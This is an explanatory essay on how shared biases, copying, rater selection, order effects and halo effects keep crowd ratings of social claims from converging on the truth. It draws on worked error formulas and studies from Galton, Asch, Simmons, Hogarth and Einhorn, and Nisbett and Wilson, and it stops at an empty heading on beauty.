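# Primacy, halo and related biases in crowd judgements of social claims

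## What is a crowd judgement, and which errors does averaging remove?

A crowd judgement is the single result that a platform or researcher gets by combining many people's votes, scores or labels. Platforms use these results to decide which posts to show first and which statements to mark as misleading. Crowds often judge social claims, which are statements about people, groups, institutions or public affairs that can be judged true, false or misleading, such as that a minister lied about a budget or that a charity spends most of its income on salaries. A rater is anyone who gives a vote, score or label, whether a paid crowd worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. The aggregation is the rule that combines the ratings into one result.

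People make some predictable mistakes when they judge claims about other people. In a primacy effect, information influences a person more if they meet it first than if they meet it later. In a halo effect, an overall impression or one striking quality changes how a person judges other qualities, so that a fluent politician also seems honest. Whether these mistakes reach the combined result depends on how far raters share them.

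Online, the combined result takes a few main forms. Discussion sites display a vote total, usually upvotes minus downvotes. Review sites publish the mean of many star ratings. In research on misinformation, raters place a headline on a scale from false to true, and the researcher uses the mean or the most common answer as a truthfulness score. On Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors write and rate notes that correct posts or add context, raters judge the helpfulness of a note about the claim rather than the claim itself. A vote total grows with the audience, so a claim that 10,000 people saw can outscore a better-liked claim that 100 people saw. A mean doesn't show the size of the audience, and a yes-or-no label shows neither that nor how close the vote was.

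### Why averaging works

The standard example of a good crowd judgement comes from a livestock exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and published an analysis in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the archive to correct small errors in his printed figures. The 787 usable entries had a median of 1,208 lb and a mean of 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's dressed weight.

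The average could be that accurate without any single visitor being so. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so an ordinary entry missed by tens of pounds, but some were too high and others too low. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, a review chapter, explains the benefit of averaging through bracketing, which means that errors fall on both sides of the truth. This is more likely when the errors are independent. If one visitor guesses 40 lb too high and another 30 lb too low, their average is only 5 lb too high. If they guess 40 lb and 30 lb too high, their average is 35 lb too high, the same as their average individual error.

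The ox example is famous partly because the crowd did so well. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, used a sample that had not been selected for the crowd's success. They compared crowd forecasts with the actual figures in 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters, which had an average of 35 economists per survey. The crowd missed by about 20 per cent on average, compared with about 22 per cent for a forecaster picked at random and 15 per cent for the winner of each contest. Averaging therefore reduced the error of a random forecaster by about two percentage points, and the mean beat every participant in only 1.5 per cent of the contests.

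The economists did not see one another's forecasts, so copying is an unlikely reason for the small gain. A more likely reason is that they worked from the same published statistics. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, calls the resulting error shared information bias and says it does not shrink as the crowd grows. Raters who have all read the same news story about a minister have much the same problem.

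### The error of an average

A simple model separates the errors that cancel from the errors that stay. Let θ be the true value and write the rating of rater i as

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Here b is the shared bias, an error that raters make in the same direction. The individual error eᵢ differs from rater to rater, averages to zero over many judgements and has variance σ². Any two raters' individual errors have correlation ρ, which is zero when the raters are independent and positive when their errors move together.

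The mean of n ratings is θ + b + ē, where ē is the mean of the individual errors, so the crowd misses the truth by b + ē. Squaring this gives b² + 2bē + ē². On average ē is zero, the middle term drops out, and what remains is b² plus the variance of ē. To find that variance, note that the sum of n errors contains n variances of size σ² and n(n−1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives σ²/n + (n−1)ρσ²/n, which rearranges to σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]. Hence

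expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

The result is a textbook one. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides, writes it with a covariance in place of ρσ², and Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the bracketed term to hiring panels and peer review. Only the last piece, (1−ρ)/n, shrinks as raters join. Take a shared bias of half a point and individual errors with a standard deviation of one point, so that b = 0.5 and σ = 1:

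| Raters | Correlation ρ | From shared bias | From individual error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.35 |

With a hundred independent raters, almost all the remaining error is shared bias. A correlation of 0.1 between raters would be hard to notice by eye, but it removes much of the benefit of adding more raters. Ten thousand such raters do no better than ten independent ones. Arbuzov expresses this as an effective number of judges, n/[1 + (n−1)ρ], where n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between them. For a hundred raters with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about nine.

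Of the two kinds of error that survive averaging, correlated error may raise one claim's score and lower the next one's, while shared bias moves every score in the same direction. On a single claim, nobody could tell them apart by looking at the total. As Arbuzov puts it, noise that judges shared "would act exactly like a shared bias".

The average of a large crowd also looks more certain than it should. In the independent case above, the mean of a hundred ratings has a standard error of 0.1, so an analyst would report a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 on either side of the mean. But the mean is, on average, half a point from the truth, so the interval will nearly always miss the truth. Arbuzov gives a more extreme example, in which twelve evaluators have personal biases that correlate at 0.9, while their moment-to-moment noise is independent. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's,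 but it removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari tried to test indirectly how much of a real crowd's error is b, using their economists' forecasts. They reasoned that if the crowd succeeds because errors scatter evenly around the truth, lopsided distributions of forecasts should go with larger crowd errors. They found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.03) and concluded that cancellation cannot be the general explanation of crowd accuracy. The test is weaker than it looks, because a shared bias shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, so a crowd's answers can be symmetrical around the wrong value. A platform faces the same difficulty in practice, since it can see the spread of its raters' answers but can't directly observe how far their centre is from the truth.

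### Variety and accuracy

A popular account of crowds holds that what they need is variety. It leans on a result that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. With c for the crowd's mean,

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The proof takes one line: write each xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), square it and average, and the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. On Galton's ox, Page gets 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. (The standard deviation that Wallis reports would put the two large numbers nearer 3,830, with a difference still close to zero.)

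Greater variance does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error, even though the variance enters with a minus sign, because the average individual error can rise with it. Suppose the truth is 10 and two raters answer 12 and 16. Their squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20. The variance is 4, and the crowd's answer is 14, with a squared error of 16. If the raters instead answer 8 and 20, the crowd's answer is still 14. The variance and the average squared error both rise by 32, to 36 and 52, so the crowd's squared error is still 16. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari make the same objection in general terms, that nobody can vary the variance and the average individual error independently. They report that the data show no meaningful correlation between the diversity of estimates and the crowd's error.

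Variety and skill also differ in how they affect the crowd's error, a point that *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) raises against political arguments for diverse assemblies. If the average individual error is zero, the crowd's error must be zero too, but no amount of variance guarantees this by itself. Variety helps when raters err in opposite directions, which corresponds to a smaller b or a smaller ρ in the error formula.

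The theorem establishes that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average member's. A LessWrong post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to reading this as a reason for modesty about one's own opinion. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a comparison with the typical member tells a well-informed rater little about whether to defer. The guarantee also holds only for averages and squared errors, and it fails for majority votes. Suppose a misleading claim leaves each of 101 independent raters with a 45 per cent chance of labelling it correctly. The majority is then right only about 16 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 raters it is almost never right. Voting pushes accuracy further above or below 50 per cent, depending on which side the typical rater is on. A small shared bias can therefore do more damage on a platform that turns ratings into a label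 than the squared-error formula would suggest.

### Football bets and a shared intuition

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, followed a crowd of this kind through a whole season of American professional football. Bookmakers set a point spread for each game, the margin by which the stronger team, the favourite, has to win for a bet on it to pay. If the New England Patriots are 6.5-point favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers, a bet on the Patriots wins only if they win by seven or more. An accurate spread gives a bet on either team an even chance of winning.

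The researchers recruited enthusiastic fans from different parts of the United States, who wagered more than $20,000 over the season. They then raised the point spreads so that favourites would fail to cover them more often than not. A crowd that understood the games would have switched to the underdogs. According to a University of Chicago release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the bettors predicted favourites 89 per cent of the time, and still did so 83 per cent of the time when told that the spreads had been increased. They did not learn from their wins and losses, and the bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that bettors explained their successes and failures in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

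Simmons later described the intuition in a Data Colada blog post, *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. Bettors first consider which team will win, which is an easier question than which will beat the spread, and the answer is usually the favourite. They should then adjust for the spread, but they rarely abandon their first impression. General expertise gives little protection against this. In a contest at the Wharton business school, with 239 predictions over 16 weeks, every one of Simmons's colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

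In the formula, b was large, and it came from how the researchers asked the question. When the crowd estimated the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side against the spread, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The crowd evidently had the football knowledge all along, but when asked to choose a side, people went with their gut instead of using it.

The accuracy of betting markets may reflect the skill of the bookmakers who set the spread rather than the wisdom of the betting crowd. Levitt (2002), using both the prices and the quantities of bets for one football season, found that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do and choose prices that exploit bettors' biases. Later betting data also fit poorly with the idea that larger crowds correct these biases. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, finds that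 the share of wagers on the favourite rises as more bettors take part, though this could be because games that attract many bettors attract more casual ones.

*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) defines a crowd as wise if its judgement is expected to be more accurate than an individual member's, as measured by average squared error. A crowd can meet this relative standard despite a large shared bias, because averaging still removes some of its members' individual errors. Beating a typical member is useful if the alternative is to ask one stranger. Absolute error matters more for a platform about to mark a claim false in front of millions of readers, and the football crowd did badly by that measure.

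The 89 per cent figure is for football scores and can't be assumed to hold for social claims. But the experiment shows that money, feedback and an explicit warning can all fail to correct an error that members of a crowd share.

### Three routes from a personal bias to the total

Each rater has their own bias, so let rater i have bias bᵢ instead of the shared bias assumed so far. The b in the formula is then the average of bᵢ over the people who actually rate. A personal bias can affect the total in three ways.

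Raters may share the error, as they did in the football case. Primacy and halo effects would produce errors of this kind, but only when they push most raters in the same direction. Suppose everyone gives extra weight to what they read first. If a site shows all its raters the accusation before the rebuttal, they all lean towards the accusation, and averaging doesn't remove the error. If the site shuffles the order, half the raters lean towards the accusation and half towards the rebuttal, so most of the effect cancels even though each person is as biased as before. A halo effect is harder to remove by shuffling, because every rater of a senator's statement knows which senator made it.

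Raters may also copy each other. Suppose each person after the first forms an independent opinion, then casts a vote that gives this opinion a weight of 0.7 and the first displayed vote a weight of 0.3. The errors of the later raters then have a correlation of about 0.16. However many people join, the mean keeps at least 0.3 of the first voter's error. This can distort the result even if no one has a biased view of the claim, because the first voter may be wrong by chance. Field experiments on voting sites have measured how strongly real voters respond to earlier votes.

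The remaining route is selection, in which biased people choose to rate. Suppose half of a population overrates a politician's claims by one point and half underrates them by one point, so that the average bias is zero. If the admirers are three times as likely to vote, they cast three quarters of the votes, and the average bias among voters is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same b as in the worked example. More votes will not reduce this bias if they come from the same mix of people. Selection can also improve a crowd's judgement. Galton thought that the sixpenny fee had kept practical jokers out of the ox competition, and the entrants included butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living. Rating a political post is free, and people with strong feelings about it have the most reason to do so.

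A platform can tell the routes apart by experiment. Hiding the running total until people have voted removes copying, and inviting raters at random removes selection if those invited respond. Any bias that remains after both steps is one the raters share.

### Claims with no agreed truth

All of this arithmetic assumes a true value θ, which for the ox was the weight of its carcass on a scale. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes two ways in which judging news is different. One is that an ox gains nothing by hiding its weight, while people who write false stories design them to seem credible. In effect, they look for claims that readers misjudge in the same way, so the stories that spread are likely to have a large b.

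The other is that somebody has to decide what counts as the right answer. Sanderson and Tucker asked professional fact-checkers to rate 135 popular articles from low-quality outlets within three days of publication, and took the checkers' most common answer as the truth. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others 72.8 per cent of the time. The checkers had little time and researched the stories online without the usual calls to original sources, so this figure probably understates what fact-checkers can do with more time. Even so, when trained judges differ this often, their most common answer is itself a small crowd judgement, with its own shared bias. A study that scores the public against it measures the difference between the two groups' biases, and can't detect any bias they have in common.

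Checking the facts cannot settle some social claims. Whether a mayor's remark was divisive, or whether a true statistic misleads, depends partly on values that reasonable raters do not share, so a low score may reflect disagreement rather than error. Researchers can still detect bias by keeping the claim fixed, changing something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order of the evidence or the first visible vote, and randomly assigning raters to the two versions. If one version produces an average of θ + b₁ and the other θ + b₂, the difference is b₁ − b₂, which does not depend on the unknown θ.

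## Does what people learn first weigh most in their judgement?

In the best-known experiment on first impressions, Asch (1946), *Forming Impressions of Personality*, described the same imaginary person to two groups and changed only the order of the adjectives. One group (34 people) heard that the person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. The other group (24 people) heard the list in reverse. Everyone then wrote a short sketch of the person and chose fitting traits from a checklist.

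Most people in the first group described an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits. Most of the second group saw a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Listeners also tended to take the ambiguous words in the middle of the list, "impulsive" and "critical", as good signs after the favourable opening and as bad signs after the unfavourable one.

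The effect was far from universal. Asch gave another 24 people both orders, one after the other, and 14 said their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. Asch also tried a list of mostly admirable traits with "evasive" either first or last, and found a weaker effect. Some listeners who heard "evasive" last played it down or ignored it, but one said it "changed my entire idea of the person".

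Asch's evidence is rough by current standards. Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also called *Forming Impressions of Personality*, point out that several of his studies had too few participants, that he ran no statistical tests, and that nobody analysed the written sketches systematically.

### Why the first traits might count for more

Asch thought that the opening words give an impression a direction, and that listeners interpret later words to fit it. On this view, "critical" means something different after "intelligent" than after "envious". Asch had some evidence that meanings shift in this way. Two groups heard a person described as "calm" and "strong", after either "kind, wise, honest" or "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", and gave synonyms for those two words. The synonyms for "calm" included gentle ones in the first group and grim ones in the second, and those for "strong"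 included words like "fearless" in the first and "ruthless" in the second. But the experiment varied the accompanying words, not their order. It shows that context affects a word's meaning, but doesn't test whether earlier context affects it more than later context.

Another of Asch's experiments bears more directly on timing. In it, 52 people heard the first three traits as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then learned that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two of them reported difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard all six traits together. Traits seem harder to combine once people have formed separate impressions from them. A reader who has formed a view of a politician before a rebuttal comes out may have the same trouble.

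A simpler explanation is that people pay less attention to later information. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *First Impressions Matter* (2016) reports that people spend less time on each successive statement about a person, and that primacy effects are stronger in people who are tired or distracted. If this is the cause, "envious" means the same wherever it comes in the list, but people give it less weight at the end.

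The primacy effect may also reflect a correct reading of the speaker rather than a bias. Speakers usually put the important things first, so someone who hears that a colleague is "vicious, witty and fun" may reasonably conclude that the viciousness is the main point. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested this explanation by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had put it in random order. If the explanation were right, the effect should have disappeared in the second group, because a random order conveys nothing about importance. Across five experiments with 2,882 participants, Sullivan found a small primacy effect and no evidence for this explanation. Simply telling a platform's raters that items are in random order would therefore probably not protect them from the effect.

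### Impressions as weighted averages

The psychologist Norman Anderson put the attention account into arithmetic. Each piece of information i has a value sᵢ, which says how favourable it is, and a weight wᵢ, which says how much it counts. The overall impression is the weighted average:

impression = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A primacy effect appears if the weights fall along the list. Here are Asch's six traits, with invented values between −3 and +3 and weights that fall from 6 to 1:

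| Trait | Value | Weight, "intelligent" first | Weight, "envious" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +3 | 6 | 1 |
| Industrious | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| Impulsive | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Stubborn | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| Envious | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| **Impression** | | **+1** | **−1** |

With equal weights, both orders would give zero. The weights in this example decline steeply. If they fell only from 1 to 0.5, in equal steps, the two impressions would be about +0.47 and −0.47.

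Because the model averages rather than adds, a mildly good trait can lower a very good impression. Someone with one trait worth +3 scores 3, and a second trait worth +1 lowers the score to 2. In the same way, adding a weak argument to a strong one could make the case for a claim less convincing.

Asch's explanation can account for exactly the same ratings. Suppose all the weights are equal, but a favourable opening raises the value of every trait by one point and an unfavourable opening lowers it by one. The two impressions are again +1 and −1. We therefore can't tell from the final ratings alone whether attention or meaning is responsible. The difference matters mostly for the remedy, because making raters slow down and attend to every item should help if their attention was falling, but not if the opening had changed what the later items meant.

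### When the last thing counts for more

In 1925 Frederick Lund looked for the same effect in persuasion by having students read a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, then one supporting the other. The side they read first had more influence. Psychologists generally accepted this until 1950, when Cromwell found the opposite, a recency effect, in which information has more influence when it comes last than when it comes earlier.

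Neither effect is logical. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds of a claim by a number for each independent piece of evidence, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the result. For example, if one piece of evidence triples the odds and another halves them, the odds rise by half whichever comes first.

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of when each effect should appear. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current opinion, the anchor, and moves it up or down as evidence comes in. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

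Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ₋₁ is the opinion before the new item, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and Sₖ is the opinion after it. The strength of the new item is s(xₖ), which is positive if it supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. R is the reference point with which the person compares the evidence, and is zero in the simplest case. The weight wₖ depends on the anchor, Sₖ₋₁. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same contrary evidence lowers a high opinion more than a low one. Supporting evidence raises a low opinion more than a high one. The simplest version sets wₖ to Sₖ₋₁ for contrary evidence and to 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for supporting evidence.

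A reader judging the claim that a mayor steered a contract to a friend starts at 0.5 and meets an accusation of strength 0.6 and a rebuttal of strength −0.6. If the accusation comes first, the reader's opinion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the rebuttal then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the rebuttal comes first, the opinion falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so in both orders the reader ends up closer to the side heard last.

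The size of the gap follows from the same rule. Let p be the strength of the supporting item, n the strength of the contrary one (ignoring its sign) and S₀ the starting opinion. With support last, the final opinion is 1 − [1 − S₀(1 − n)](1 − p). With support first, it is [1 − (1 − S₀)(1 − p)](1 − n). Subtracting the second from the first leaves pn, which is 0.36 in the example. The gap doesn't depend on the starting opinion, so it would be the same for a sceptic and a believer.

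If both items point the same way, order makes no difference. Supporting items of strength 0.6 and 0.2 take the reader from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, summarise the model's predictions as strong recency for conflicting evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions and found recency with inconsistent evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product pn implies, and it remained significant after training meant to help participants understand the task.

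All of this assumes that people revise their opinion after every item. When they answer only at the end, the model predicts primacy, because the first item becomes the anchor and people adjust once for all the other items together. The anchor is then the natural reference point. Suppose a listener moves 60 per cent of the way from the first trait on Asch's list to the average of the other five. The first trait then has 40 per cent of the total weight and each of the others has 12 per cent. With the values in the table, the impression is +0.84 when the list opens favourably and −0.84 when it opens unfavourably.

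Asch's participants heard the whole list before they wrote anything, so the model fits the main result. It fits less well with the listeners who said they had waited until the end and noticed no difference. Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) varied the timing of the judgement more directly. They showed viewers footage of an ultimate Frisbee player, with the best skills either first or last. Viewers who assessed the player at the end showed primacy. Those who made a full assessment after each skill showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency in that case.

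*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the model in which R is the minimum strength that people expect of an argument, so supporting evidence weaker than R counts against the claim. If R is 0.3, for example, a supporting argument of strength 0.2 lowers readers' opinion of the claim. A set of arguments that all favour the same side can therefore produce the same kind of order effect as conflicting evidence.

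### Why the direction is hard to predict

Recency also has a purely statistical explanation. In one common task, people see beads drawn from one of two boxes and estimate which box it is. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models a person who gives too little weight to their existing belief whenever a new bead arrives. If that weight is 0.9, after eight beads the person has discounted the first one seven times, and it counts 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, as much as the last.

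In older experiments of this kind, Peterson and DuCharme (1967) found that early draws had more influence than those in the middle, and Pitz and Reinhold (1968) found the same for the latest draws. Both can be true, because people may overweight both ends of a sequence. The usual experiment can't detect this. It compares a sequence that favours first one answer and then the other with the same sequence reversed, which shows only which end has more influence. Someone who gave the first and last items equal extra weight would show no order effect.

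Studies of cause and effect often use the same reversal, according to *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, and their results disagree. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* cites one study that found primacy, one that found recency and one that found neither. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that persuasion researchers largely agree that order matters, but not on whether earlier or later information has more influence.

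Some of the disagreement comes from differences between people. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) gave mock jurors an ambiguous confession that each side said supported its own story. Jurors who enjoy effortful thinking tended to agree with the side that spoke first, and those who don't with the side that spoke last. Petty and colleagues (2001) found that this pattern held when arguments for and against a policy came in separate blocks, and reversed when they did not. Familiarity with the topic also matters. In Lana's (1961) experiment, people who had heard a long talk on an unfamiliar topic twelve days earlier leaned towards the first argument, and people who had heard no talk leaned towards the last.

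This variety reduces the average bias of a crowd whose members all see the evidence in the same order. If 60 per cent of raters lean two points towards the side presented first and 40 per cent lean two points towards the side presented last, the average lean is 0.4 points towards the first. A strong primacy effect in one type of person is therefore little evidence of a shared bias in a mixed crowd.

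### Replications, and a study that found no primacy

Sullivan's experiments are the best evidence that Asch's order effect is real but modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three replications of Asch's paper, two with mixed outcomes and one that failed. The failed one, by Nauts and colleagues, tested the "primacy of warmth" rather than the effect of order. Primacy of warmth is the idea that information about a person's warmth affects impressions more than information about their competence, wherever it appears in the list.

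Nauts and colleagues showed one of seven trait lists to each of 1,023 people online, then asked them to rank the traits by importance. On one list, which put "warm" among words like "intelligent" and "industrious", 19.5 per cent ranked "warm" first and 55.3 per cent ranked "intelligent" first. On lists that put "warm" or "cold" among words like "shallow" and "vain", about 7 per cent ranked "warm" or "cold" first. The researchers concluded that warmth has no general priority and that its role depends on context, which is closer to what Asch had argued. "Intelligent" was also the first word on its list, so its high rank may be partly due to its position, which the study did not vary. One of the two mixed results in the atlas also comes from a repeat of Asch's warm–cold experiment, so Sullivan's is the only one of the three studies that tests the order effect.

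The most serious challenge to primacy comes from research on people judging real behaviour. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 perceivers watched videos of 200 people in ten situations. The researchers preregistered their analyses (committed to them in advance) and tested separate subsamples of about 200 perceivers, moving from exploratory to increasingly confirmatory tests. They expected a primacy effect but found none. Judgements from later situations were more closely associated with overall impressions than judgements from earlier ones.

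This pattern could arise without a recency effect, because perceivers knew more about the person by the later situations. A perceiver with no order bias might give all ten situations equal weight, with each judgement being the average of everything seen so far. If the situations are independent and equally variable, this perceiver's judgement after situation k has a correlation of √(k/10) with the final impression. That is 0.32 after the first situation, 0.71 after the fifth and 1 after the tenth. The researchers call the pattern they found an "acquaintance effect".

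Sullivan's result and this one can both be true. Sullivan changed the order of identical information and measured the difference it made, while the video study measured how well judgements at different stages matched the overall impression. The material also differed. A list of adjectives is short and leaves much to be inferred, so an early word can influence how people interpret the rest, but ten situations supply enough behaviour to correct a hasty first judgement. Perceivers who judge each situation as it comes are also revising step by step, and the belief-adjustment model doesn't predict primacy in that case.

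The use of video cannot be the whole explanation. The Hong Kong textbook describes an experiment by Edward Jones in which participants watched a tape of a woman taking an intelligence test. She gave the same number of correct answers in both versions, but participants thought her more intelligent when most of the correct answers came early.

### From people to claims

Most of this research uses invented people, beads or mock trials. A rater on a platform more often has to decide whether a statement is true, using several pieces of evidence from sources of different quality. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to that task. Students estimated how likely a military attack was after receiving confirming and disconfirming information from experts and friends in various orders. Their estimates rose when confirming information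 from an expert came first, and fell when disconfirming information from a friend came first.

That looks like primacy for a factual question, though the scenario was hypothetical and the students had no stake in the answer. Neither this experiment nor Sullivan's combined raters' judgements of a real public claim, so the size of a primacy effect in such a crowd must be inferred from other tasks. The best guess from Sullivan's work is that the effect is small.

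### Fixed and random order in a crowd

Small effects on individuals can still matter to a large crowd. Suppose raters score the claim about the mayor from 0 to 100, and would average 50 if order had no influence. Reading the accusation first raises a rater's score by two points, and reading the rebuttal first lowers it by two. Raters otherwise differ from each other independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The gap between the two orders is a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. The error formula for an average gives these expected squared errors, measured from the score of 50:

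| Raters | Everyone reads the accusation first | Order chosen at random for each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 404 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 4.04 | 0.04 |

Shuffling the order does not change a single rater's expected squared error, because the rater is still two points off in one direction or the other. With 10,000 raters who all read the accusation first, the order effect accounts for 99 per cent of the error.

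Shuffling removes the error from a large crowd only if the effect is symmetric. Suppose that reading the accusation first adds three points and reading the rebuttal first subtracts one. The average over both orders is then one point too high, however many people take part. A symmetric effect of two points each way would produce the same four-point gap between the groups, so a platform couldn't tell from the gap whether the average was wrong. Symmetry isn't a safe assumption. Garnefeld and Steinhoff (2013) gave people day-by-day descriptions of a hotel stay, and found that a good experience counted for more at the beginning and a bad one for more at the end.

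Showing half the raters the list backwards may not balance the weights of more than two pieces of evidence. It does if the weights fall steadily from first to last, as in the table of Asch's traits, where each trait's two weights add up to seven. But if raters overweight both ends, so that four items get weights of 3, 1, 1 and 3, reversing the list leaves the outer items at 3 and the inner ones at 1. The platform would then have to rotate the items so that each appears equally often in every position, which gives each an average weight of 2.

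People on a live platform often see evidence in the order it is published. An accusation usually comes out before its rebuttal, and some people vote before the rebuttal exists. Even with no primacy bias, they would be voting on only one side's evidence. A separate problem is that later voters may copy them. A platform can shuffle the evidence only for people who arrive once both sides are available.

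When one person decides alone, correcting the order of evidence makes more sense than randomising it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) describes an interface that eliminated an order effect by rearranging documents to create the opposite bias. Forensic scientists have a procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, which starts with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing evidence, but it requires agreement on which evidence that is. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's allegation of abuse, given a transcript and a recording of the child's interview and a written statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording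 the least biased evidence, and others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. If such experts pooled their conclusions, their different orders would cancel some of the order effects, whereas a common rule would leave them all with whatever bias its order produced.

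## Does one quality change how people judge the others?

A halo effect occurs when one impression influences the others. Unlike order effects, which depend on when people receive information, it can distort a judgement even when people have all the information at once. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after analysing how army officers had rated their men.

The officers were supposed to judge each quality separately. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings of flying ability, a specialised skill.

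Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even". The evenness is more telling, because intelligence plausibly helps a man to lead but has little to do with his build. An accurate judge's ratings of intelligence should therefore correlate much less with physique than with leadership, but this judge's two correlations were nearly the same. Thorndike concluded that raters saw each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling affect every score. But without independent measurements of the cadets, he couldn't say how high the correlations ought to have been.

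### One instructor, filmed twice

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) avoided this problem by changing one thing about a person and trying to keep the rest the same. They filmed two interviews with a French-speaking Belgian college instructor who had a fairly strong accent. In the warm version, he said he enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

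Half of the 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan watched the warm interview, and the other half watched the cold one. Each interview lasted about seven minutes. The students believed the study was about whether short videos produce the same ratings as a whole term of teaching. They rated how much they would like the teacher, then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

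The instructor scored 5.48 out of 8 for liking in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold version. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but nearly everyone in the cold group found it irritating. The published test statistics imply gaps between the groups of roughly 0.9 standard deviations for appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.7 for accent, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

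The man may also have smiled more when he acted warmly, so the researchers showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. But 34 students may be too few to detect a moderate difference, and without sound they couldn't judge whether he softened his accent when he was being friendly.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked 34 students whether liking the teacher had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. One young woman said she had judged his appearance before he spoke, "and then I stuck with it". The researchers asked another 56 students the reverse, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said all three had made them like him less. These students apparently had cause and effect backwards, because it was his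 manner that the researchers had changed. Asking raters whether a speaker's personality swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

### Beauty and other qualities

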